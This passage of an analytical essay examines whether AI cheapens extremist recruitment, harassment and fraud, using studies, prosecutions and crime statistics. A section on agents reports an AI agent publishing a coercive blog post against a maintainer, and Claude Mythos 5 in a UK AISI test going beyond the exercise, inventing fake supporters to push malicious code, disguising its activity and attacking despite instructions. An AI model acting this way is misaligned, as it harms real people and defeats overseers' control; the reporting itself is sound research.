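The models were also much better at discouraging people from promoting a theory in public than at getting them to do it. In the fourth study, arguing against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22. Arguing for a theory made people at most 9 points more likely to share a post promoting it, and that increase could have been due to chance. Someone who comes to suspect a cover-up after ten minutes with a chatbot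 is still far from joining a movement. The experiments show that LLMs can do the arguing part of a recruiter's job, but they don't test whether LLMs can keep someone company for months, isolate them from their family or move them to violence.

### Attackers who talked to chatbots

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a loaded crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He said he had come to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion on the app Replika and told it about his plan. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) recounts that its replies were encouraging. In 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years. The court heard that he had earlier applied for military and police jobs, hoping to get close to the royal family, so the idea came before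 the chatbot. The companion may have strengthened his resolve, but nobody had set it up to recruit him.

In most of the recent cases, the attacker used AI as an assistant. A 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written his manifesto with ChatGPT, according to DW. That month, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He had researched explosives with an AI chat app, according to US prosecutors' complaint against an alleged accomplice. The alleged accomplice had met him through an online community that opposed human reproduction, supplied chemicals and stayed at his house. Personal contact therefore still played a large part in that attack.

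*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), by ICCT researchers, counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), which helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, lists more than 30 public cases worldwide of AI as an "operational assistant" in terrorism or mass violence, with links to over 70 deaths. Neither count shows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. As chatbots become everyday tools, more attackers will have used one whether or not it made a difference.

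Chatbots seem to be taking over part of the recruiter's old role. Islamic State members in conflict zones used to contact sympathizers abroad, encourage them and help them plan. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* that lone attackers have "to a certain extent" moved to AI for that support, though he doesn't think it has replaced the humans. In these cases, the attacker was already willing and went looking for help, so AI saved the work of the planner who would have answered.

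### A chatbot that agrees and a chatbot that recruits

A chatbot can contribute to radicalization even when no extremist is involved. A user brings a grievance, and the chatbot agrees with it day after day because its developer trained it to be pleasant. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) argues that officials who look for extremists could miss this.

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested how readily this happens by sending ten chatbots a series of messages expressing antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants and coding about 1,800 replies. Arya, the chatbot from the social network Gab, gave high-risk answers in 162 of 180 cases. Mainstream chatbots did so in about one in 30, and their high-risk answers mostly validated conspiracy theories and seldom called for violence. The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6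 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations went on, and AI companions were riskier than general assistants. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the test shows how a chatbot would reply to an extremist but not whether the replies make anyone more extreme.

Arya goes further than an agreeable assistant, since the researchers attribute its answers mainly to how Gab designed it. But users still have to come to it. A recruiting chatbot would seek out a target, build a relationship and steer the person toward a group or an attack.

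There appears to be no public case of an extremist group gaining a recruit by using a chatbot in this way. Europol states that extremists used bots and chatbots to "boost recruitment", but gives no example with the claim. The character Hall met did try to recruit him, but he had gone looking for such characters, and its existence doesn't show that a terrorist group made it. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, questions whether Hall's evidence supports his warning.

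This absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ICCT researchers deliberately focused on attack planning and their list could miss a recruiting chatbot. A group could also run an open-weight model over private messages, and its targets might never learn they had been talking to an AI. Still, investigators read attackers' phones after an arrest, so evidence of a successful AI recruiter should eventually turn up.

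### Replacing the protection

Platforms have the most experience with removing recruiters' accounts. In August 2015, Twitter suspended at least 500 of the accounts Berger was monitoring. He found that suspensions had greatly reduced the reach of the Islamic State's mass propaganda, but many users made new accounts. Those who returned often followed fewer people and stopped following mainstream accounts, so the suspensions may have deepened their isolation. In about half of the American arrest cases Berger reviewed, the suspect had used Facebook, which removed extremists more aggressively than Twitter.

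In 2025, Europol and EU member states sent 61,412 requests to remove terrorist content to 99 companies. This figure doesn't show how many people the authorities kept from joining. Suspending a human recruiter's account also interrupts relationships that took hundreds of hours to build. An AI recruiter could resume from its saved conversations if the target accepted a message from a new account. The effectiveness of removal would then depend on how expensive new accounts are.

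AI counter-dialogue has better experimental support. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI conversations. It still works when AI does the recruiter's work, because AI does the defender's work too. The difficulty is getting people to take part. The volunteers in these trials had agreed to discuss their beliefs, whereas someone like Alex had friends who told her to avoid outsiders. A chatbot also can't do much good on a subject that never comes up, as the stealth experiment showed.

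A chatbot might do more when a user raises an extremist idea unprompted. In the test by Dukić and colleagues, Claude was the only model that consistently calmed the conversation while recognizing signs of radicalization. This suggests that a chatbot can give suitable replies, but the researchers didn't measure whether a real extremist would listen.

Dukić and colleagues also want AI companies to refer worrying users to support workers and not just block their accounts. A ban ends a user's contact with one company but doesn't address what the user intends. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* reports that OpenAI banned the future attacker's account eight months before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, in which eight people died, but didn't alert the police.

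Reporting every worrying user to the police would produce many false alarms. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a detection system catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand other users. It would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real one. Offering someone a conversation with a support worker does much less harm if the alarm is false, so companies could offer it on weaker evidence. Dukić and colleagues recommend such referrals, but without trial evidence that people accept the offer or that it changes what they do. Referral also depends on trained people, who can speak to only a few users a day, while a recruiter's AI could speak to thousands.

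## Harassment: when the number of attackers can be faked

Recruiters and scammers need their targets to do something, but a harasser usually wants to frighten or exhaust someone until they stop speaking. A threat can do that even if the target never answers. Someone can ignore 500 phishing emails and lose only a few minutes, but if they get 500 messages wishing them dead, they have suffered much of the harm before they can block the senders.

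Both the number of messages and the apparent number of people sending them add to the harm of harassment. Fifty insults from fifty accounts look like public opinion rather than one person's grudge, and an employer or a platform may mistake them for that too. Faking such a crowd used to take a lot of work. Unless the harassment turns into blackmail, there is also no payment for a bank to stop.

### Who puts in the hours

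Some harassers are employees. A government that hires people to abuse its critics can use AI to spend less on wages or to produce more abuse for the same budget.

Automating a volunteer mob saves no wages, because its members are unpaid. Hundreds of people each spend a few minutes on a target, often for fun. But somebody first has to interest those people, which most people with a grudge can't do. With software that runs a hundred accounts, someone with no followers can produce what looks like a mob.

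An obsessed individual also works for free, but only for so many hours a day. Someone who spends four hours every evening on messages that take two minutes each can send 120, and they will probably all sound like the same person. With AI, that person could send many more messages and make them sound like they came from different people. The number of victims would grow less than the number of messages, because a stalker usually fixates on particular people.

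The effort that harassment required probably protected people most from those who were only mildly angry with them. A student annoyed with a classmate might humiliate her if it took ten seconds, but not if it took an evening.

### Hundreds of paid operators in China

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes paid, covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The company banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked the model to polish status reports on these "cyber special operations". According to one report, 300 operators worked on them in the user's province, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operations used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms.

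Much of this comes from the user's own progress reports, and people who write those have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI compared the claims with public posts where it could. The user described provoking arguments with Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X, then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. The operators also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his. In late November 2025, X was restricting Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up impostors. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

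In another case, the user described a fake obituary and gravestone photos for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on posts matching this description in 2023. The operators also claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan account, to post hostile comments, send terrorist images privately and file false reports.

AI could write the comments, but much of the work happened offline. According to the user, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law, and plainclothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. The reports also described false accusations made to employers and landlords. A language model can't put up posters, and a target who knows that the police can reach their parents will read an anonymous insult differently.

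ChatGPT did little except edit. In mid-October 2025 the user asked it to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The posts that OpenAI found didn't appear to come from its models. According to the user's reports, the teams ran open-weight models, mostly Chinese, on their own computers for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing.

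The campaigns reached few people. The user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments. No video that OpenAI found on one anti-Takaichi YouTube channel had more than four views. These figures are strong evidence that the campaigns failed as propaganda, but weaker evidence that they failed as harassment, because an insult in someone's replies can work even if only its target reads it. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up, but Hui's account and two others named as targets in the reports were still active at the end of November.

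How much more abuse could AI buy for the same money? Leaving out the offline work, a paid campaign can send roughly

N = B / (w × t + a / m + k)

messages, where B is the budget, w is the hourly wage, t is the number of hours per message, a is the cost of a fake account, m is the number of messages an account sends before the platform removes it, and k is the cost of the AI. Suppose an operator earns $2.25 an hour and spends two minutes on each message, or 7.5 cents. If a 10-cent account lasts for ten messages, it adds 1 cent to each. Software that writes a message for a tenth of a cent then lets the same budget pay for almost eight times as many. If the account lasts for only two messages, the gain is about 2.5-fold.

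These prices are invented, but they show why removing accounts still helps when writing is almost free. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts in the first few days.

### Three million images in eleven days

Abuse by ordinary people increased in a different way when X, Elon Musk's social network, made sexual fakes easy to produce. On December 29, 2025, X began letting users alter real photos with its chatbot, Grok, which would undress the people in them, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Making a convincing fake had once required skill with photo-editing software, and later a specialized "nudify" app. Now a user could type a short request, and Grok would post the result publicly on X, where the victim's friends might see it.

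The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes how CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly over 11 days and used AI to help classify them. In the sample, 12,995 images (65 percent) were sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total, or 190 a minute. CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children.

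Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on the 3 million figure is only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is much less precise because it rests on about 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classifier mistakes could shift both totals further.

The 3 million figure is also not a count of victims, because some of the images may show consenting adults or people who don't exist. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH didn't look at the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives a figure of at least 1.8 million, counting only images of women over nine days. That is at least 200,000 a day, compared with 273,000 a day in CCDH's estimate.

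Even the lower figure is far more than people would have made by hand. If each fake took half an hour, 1.8 million would take 900,000 hours, enough to keep more than 8,000 people working twelve hours a day for the nine days. Very few users would have done that work, so the effort probably limited how many fakes were made. But the counts start after the feature appeared, so they don't show how many such images people were already making with other tools.

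X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14. Charging for the feature discourages casual users and leaves a payment record, but it also means the company sells the abusive images it fails to block. Removal was also slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15, including one made from a selfie a child took before school. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

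### The maintainer and the AI agent

In both of those cases, a person chose the target. That may not be true of an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting tool for the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a small code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and presented the rejection as discrimination against AI, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

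The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator had set up the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and keep a blog about it. The operator claimed they sent it only occasional messages of five to ten words and did not read the post before it appeared. The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions and not back down, but also not to "be an asshole". They contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

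Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75 percent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 percent, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5 percent. In favor of autonomy, the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched and written them. It also apologized and attacked nobody else, which a troll would have been less likely to do. But nobody can verify the operator's story or see a full log of the agent's activity, and the operator could have intervened at any time during the 59 hours. People had also posed as AI agents before. 404 Media notes that a social network for agents turned out to contain a lot of human activity.

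Shambaugh argues that an agent's exact degree of autonomy matters little to victims, because personalized defamation now takes little effort either way. He is right about the effort, but the degree of autonomy still matters for prevention. Fear of prosecution might stop someone from ordering an attack, but it won't stop an operator who has no idea that one is coming. How well others can see what an agent is doing also matters. In Shambaugh's case, the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

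He also calls this kind of attack effective, which is harder to judge from his case. The post didn't get the code accepted, and his account of it won him a good deal of sympathy. But someone without an audience would have had a harder time answering 1,100 words of accusations that appear in searches for their name. Shambaugh also found that an Ars Technica article about the incident attributed quotes to him that AI had made up, and the site later admitted it.

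This was a single post by one named agent, which did not pose as multiple attackers. Alignment researchers at Anthropic (2026) call it a real-world warning sign and describe it as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision.

### Fake supporters in a security test

Five months later, another agent also faked a crowd. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

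In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, one account posed as another human user and endorsed the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

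The agent was trying to get code approved, and nothing suggests that it was trying to cause distress. But it used the method of a harassment campaign, in which invented people put pressure on a real one. Another agent left messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. A group of fake identities can therefore outlast the agent that created it.

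AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe that no solution existed within the rules, though it behaved this way in other runs too. The public versions of these models don't work under such conditions, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

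In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had simply failed to realize that the maintainer was real. They restarted the task in a simulation, at the point where the agent was about to submit the code, and edited its summary of earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this evidence, when asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with as many as 16 such edits, it attacked in every attempt they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 attempts.

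Telling an agent that its target is real is therefore weak protection. Mythos 5 often explained away the evidence, for example by inferring that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such files too. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would hurt someone.

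The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it did better partly because it noticed that it might be in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because of this awareness. If awareness explains most of the improvement, it might not carry over to real work.

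Neither agent was trying to make money, so weighing the cost of an attack against its expected proceeds explains neither case. Shambaugh became a target by rejecting a piece of code, and the other maintainer became one because Mythos 5 identified the project as a way to solve its challenge. An agent that runs around the clock can encounter many people who keep it from finishing a task.

### Stalkers with chatbots

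Court cases show more familiar attackers using AI. James Florence, a Massachusetts man, agreed in early 2025 to plead guilty to a cyberstalking campaign that had lasted about seven years. According to prosecutors, he set up chatbots that posed as one of his victims, a university professor, and gave them her home address so that they could invite strangers there. He had begun the campaign years before such chatbots were available, so he had already found the time without AI. The chatbots gave him a way to involve other people, who might have gone to her home believing she had invited them.

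In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Brett Dadig with stalking more than ten women. They alleged that he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend and took its answers as encouragement to continue. The chatbot's role resembles that of the agreeable chatbots in the research on radicalization, and nothing in the charges indicates that it saved him labor.

Two prosecutions can't show whether stalking is rising. Cases reach court long after the events, and only when the police identify someone. Reports from AI companies don't show this either. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of misuse, including surveillance of dissidents but not harassment.

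Surveys of victims would be better evidence if researchers asked the same questions before and after these tools spread. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 1.3 percent of Americans aged 16 or over were victims of stalking in 2019, down from 1.5 percent in 2016, which gives a baseline from before LLMs could do a stalker's work. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, published by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues in 2024, 2.2 percent said they had been victims of sexual fakes. A single survey can show that the problem is widespread but not that it is growing, and this one came before Grok's image feature. Many victims also can't know how many people are behind the abuse they receive, or whether software wrote it.

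### Keeping strangers out

A reader commenting on Shambaugh's post describes deleting a social media page because a stalker had sent 300 bots to insult her. Nobody has verified the story, but it illustrates how most platforms' defenses leave the work to the victim. If she spends 20 seconds blocking each account, blocking all 300 takes an hour and 40 minutes. The stalker's software may be able to create replacements in less time.

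Limiting messages from strangers avoids this race. If only people the target already knows can send her private messages, 50,000 fake accounts are blocked just as 50 would be. The limit is therefore a replacement safeguard, and many platforms already offer it. It suits people who use social media to talk to friends. But a journalist who needs tips, or a maintainer whose job is to review strangers' code, would lose much of what the account is for, and the harasser may have wanted to drive them out of public contact.

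The limit also covers only part of the harm. It would have stopped the terrorist images that Chinese operators claimed to have sent privately, but not the posts about Jie Lijian's death, a Grok image on someone else's page, or an accusation on an agent's own blog.

Bulk blocking can protect people who need to stay reachable by letting them block or hide a whole class of accounts at once, such as all those created in the past month. Such a rule doesn't depend on recognizing AI-written text, which can differ in every message. Creation dates could have helped identify accounts in the Chinese campaign. OpenAI found five Bluesky accounts impersonating Hui Bo that were all created on the same day, and many of the anti-Takaichi accounts were only days or weeks old. But an age limit would have missed one account in that campaign that had already attacked a dissident ten months earlier, and it would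 also block genuine newcomers. These examples suggest which accounts a filter could catch, but not how much it would reduce the abuse a target receives.

Platforms and institutions can also stop giving weight to numbers that are easy to fake. If a platform judges a reported post on its content, a thousand false complaints do no more damage than one. Mythos 5's invented supporters also failed because the maintainer looked at the code, which endorsements couldn't make safe. GitHub, where both maintainers work, lets a project temporarily restrict comments and code changes to people who have contributed before. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human.

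### Removing images and banning the tools

Blocking whoever posted a sexual fake doesn't stop other people from seeing it, so the law has concentrated on removal. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including realistic AI-made ones, of an identifiable person without consent. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about.

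Some evidence suggests that a legal duty changes what platforms do. In 2024, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images of people who don't exist on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the other 25 within three weeks. Copyright law already gave X a strong reason to act quickly, whereas the rule against nonconsensual nudity was only X's own policy. The Take It Down Act gives requests to remove nonconsensual intimate images similar legal backing, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

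Outsiders can't easily judge whether platforms have met the deadline since May 2026, because the act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how long they take to handle them. Repeating the Michigan test would give a direct answer for any platform that allowed it. The 29 percent of images still accessible in January 2026 is only a rough comparison, because the 48 hours start when a victim makes a request, and nobody knows how many of those children or their parents had made one.

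The deadline also leaves the victim with work that grows with the number of images. She has to find and report each one, because the duty to remove copies covers only identical ones. A harasser who makes 100 different fakes at ten seconds each spends about 17 minutes. If the victim needs five minutes to find and report each one, she spends more than eight hours.

Harassers could also use fast removal against their targets. The Chinese operators claimed to have forged documents from a US county court, hoping a platform would take down a critic's posts. The Take It Down Act has no specific penalty for a false request, and a platform that faces a fine for acting too slowly may remove a lawful picture without checking. The act covers only intimate images, which limits this risk, but a false claim could still get a news photo or an adult performer's own work removed.

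A ban on nudify tools applies earlier, before an image exists. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which together received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city attorney later reported that ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer available in California. This is evidence that a legal threat can close sites, but it doesn't show that fewer people became victims, since users could have moved to other sites. In December 2025 the British government announced that it would make it a crime to create or supply such tools.

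Open-weight image models limit what any ban can achieve, because someone determined enough can run one at home. The Grok episode suggests that most users aren't that determined. They made fakes when a button appeared on a site they already had open, so a ban that required even half an hour of searching and installing would restore some of the old effort barrier. It would do much less to protect a victim whose stalker already spends every evening harassing her.

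## Was labor the real limit? Crime figures and other bottlenecks

Complaints to the FBI about romance scams rose by 29 percent in 2025. If human effort was what protected most people from fraud, fraud should have grown far more than that by now, because a tenfold fall in the price of labor can make several times as many people worth attacking.

One explanation is that few criminals yet use AI for more than polishing messages. Another is that labor was never the main limit, because gangs were already short of ways to collect the money.

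### Plenty of passwords, few ways to get the money out

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that a thief with only a bank password must find it hard to send money in a way that nobody can trace or reverse. US rules limit a customer's liability to $50 when a thief empties their account online. If a password were enough to make such transfers easily, any dishonest customer could send their own money to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks couldn't survive offering refunds on those terms.

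Thieves get around this with money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their own accounts, often because they think it is a real job. In the paper's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 and wires the other $8,100 abroad, signing for it in person. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the mule bears the $8,100 loss instead of the victim.

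The journalist Brian Krebs, who says he has interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer. One network of infected computers was collecting bank passwords at a rate of about 300,000 a year, so using them all would have taken about 300,000 mules. Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available mule. Criminals advertised logins for 5 percent or less of the money in the account, which suggests that emptying the account was the difficult part.

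Those prices come from advertisements, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no study that had observed an actual sale. According to jabenninghoff (2012), in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, Krebs also objected that the main victims were small businesses, which the refund rules don't protect. That is a good objection to the claim that mules bear the losses, but it doesn't show that mules were plentiful.

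### Ten times the victims, the same income

Suppose a gang persuades 20 people a month to send $9,000 each and has 20 mule accounts, each of which can take one transfer before a bank freezes it. The mules keep a tenth. The gang's monthly income is

income = $8,100 × min(V, M)

where V is the number of victims ready to pay, M is the number of transfers the accounts can take, and min means the smaller of the two. With 20 of each, the gang makes $162,000. If AI raises V to 200 and M stays at 20, it still makes $162,000. The other 180 people believe the story but keep their money.

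The gang can still benefit from AI without deceiving more people. If AI cuts the cost of persuading each victim from $3,000 to $300, the gang saves $54,000 a month while still deceiving 20 people.

In practice, M isn't fixed. The gang could spend its savings on more accounts, though if every gang did so, the price of an account would rise. Recruiting mules also takes persuasion, which AI can help with. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) reports that scammers find unwitting mules through job offers and romance scams. Mules may therefore have been scarce in 2011 partly because there were too few people to recruit them.

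A case in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, shows that one bank account can receive millions of dollars from fraud but can quickly become useless to the fraudsters. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying property was tricked into sending more than $1.3 million to an account whose owner was also a scam victim and had instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI got the bank to freeze the account. The next month, a city government office in Oregon was tricked into sending more than $6 million to the same account. The bank that had frozen the account flagged the transfer, and the sending bank recalled the money.

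### What cryptocurrency changed

Florêncio and Herley limited their argument to passwords stolen from US bank customers. In romance-baiting, the victim makes the payment, usually by buying cryptocurrency and sending it to an address the scammer controls. Scammers can create as many addresses as they like without showing identification, and a bank can't recall the payment. The victim therefore does the mule's job of turning a reversible bank balance into an irreversible payment.

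Scammers still need to turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend, and an exchange or the police may freeze it before they do. But they no longer need a fresh bank account for every few victims. This matters most for newcomers, who can download an open-weight model but have no network of money mules.

If cashing out was the limit, crimes whose victims can pay in cryptocurrency should have grown faster than crimes that depend on bank transfers. The FBI's figures allow a rough comparison.

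| Crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change | Share of 2025 losses in complaints that mention cryptocurrency | Share in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% | 84% | 7.3% |
| Fake technical support | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% | 57% | 0.9% |
| Romance and fake-relative scams | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% | 42% | 2.0% |
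| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | +102% | 35% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% | 3% | 1.0% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and gets a company to wire money. It is one of the most profitable uses of spear-phishing, so convincing emails that take little effort to write should have helped it a great deal. Yet losses hardly changed in two years, while losses to investment scams nearly doubled. This fits the view that cashing out was a tighter limit than labor, because companies seldom pay suppliers in cryptocurrency.

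Companies may also have become better at checking payment requests, which would hold losses down no matter how many mules there were. Five crimes are too few to settle the matter, and they don't fit the pattern perfectly. Government impersonation grew faster than romance scams even though it had a smaller cryptocurrency share.

Some scammers still go to great trouble to collect the money. In 2025, the FBI received about 725 complaints about schemes that send a courier to pick up gold or cash from the victim, with an average loss of about $430,000. An LLM can't replace the courier, and a scammer who could easily move that much money electronically would have no reason to send one.

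### Rising losses in America, falling losses in Britain

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. They then took three years to double, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26 percent from the year before. Reported fraud losses therefore grew faster in percentage terms before ChatGPT than after it.

Labor may still have been important. The early growth came as scam compounds were expanding, so syndicates may have found another source of cheap labor before AI. Compound insiders supported this explanation when they described trafficked workers as cheaper than AI.

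The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion in 2024. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) cites FTC figures showing that 6 percent of victims aged 60 and over lost $100,000 or more, and that they accounted for 70 percent of the age group's total losses. The number who lost that much rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025.

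If scams take less effort, the added victims should mostly be people with less money, because rich people were always worth a scammer's time. The FTC's figures suggest the opposite. The FBI's figures for cryptocurrency investment scams fit the prediction better. Complaints rose 48 percent in 2025 but losses rose only 25 percent, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16 percent, though a single year's fall could have many causes.

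Most victims never report a fraud. The FTC estimates that people aged 60 and over lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, compared with the $3 billion they reported. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the scale of underreporting "is not well understood", particularly for high losses. Reported losses can still show a trend if the share of victims who report stays the same, but nobody knows whether it does.

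British losses moved in the opposite direction for several years. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted £583 million in losses in 2021 to scams in which the victim made the payment, and £451 million in 2024. Losses then rose by 12 percent in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Scammers can use the same AI, in the same language, on British and American victims, so the difference suggests that local conditions, such as how people pay and what their banks check, have so far mattered more than how much labor it takes to converse with victims.

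Romance scams may now be increasing in both Britain and the United States. The British bank Lloyds recorded a 24 percent rise in reports to August 2026. In the United States, romance-scam losses reported by the FTC rose 22 percent in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Sounds Alarm as Imposter Scams Steal $3.5 Billion*. Lloyds's figure covers only its own customers, and some of the rise may come from people recognizing scams more often. Even if both increases are real, causes other than AI could easily produce rises of about a quarter.

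### What the AI label counts

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints in 2025. It received 22,364 that year, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 percent of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for 71 percent of the AI-related losses.

The label covers any complaint that mentions AI, so it could include one from someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading program" even if a person wrote every message. It would probably miss someone who spent months chatting with a worker who used ChatGPT to translate, because a good translation looks like ordinary writing. Most volunteers in the week-long WhatsApp experiment didn't suspect an AI either.

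Many victims don't know they are being scammed. In 2025, an FBI operation reached 3,780 people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78 percent were unaware of the fraud.

The FBI notes that investment complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses, and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but there would also be a gap this large if most of these scams used no AI. The report also gives two different totals for losses in complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, $659 million in one table and $742 million in another.

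The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's corresponding figures. The $6.3 billion figure therefore adjusts for underreporting but adds no new information about how often scammers use AI.

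### Other reasons the numbers moved

Some of the growth came from scalable attacks, such as bulk texting, that needed little labor long before LLMs. Reports of government impersonation rose by 40 percent in 2025, an increase that the FTC (2026) attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

Changes in how people report crimes, or how officials sort them, can look like changes in crime. Losses that the FBI classes as phishing or spoofing rose more than elevenfold between 2023 and 2025, while complaints fell by 36 percent. A switch from bulk phishing to well-aimed messages would produce this pattern. But the share of these complaints from people aged 60 and over also jumped, from 1 percent to 25 percent. Criminals are unlikely to have changed their targets that much in two years, so a change in recording is a more likely explanation.

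The FBI's loss figure for fake recovery services, which promise to get stolen money back, is $1.4 billion. That figure can include losses from the original scam, so it is a poor measure of what the recovery scams themselves took.

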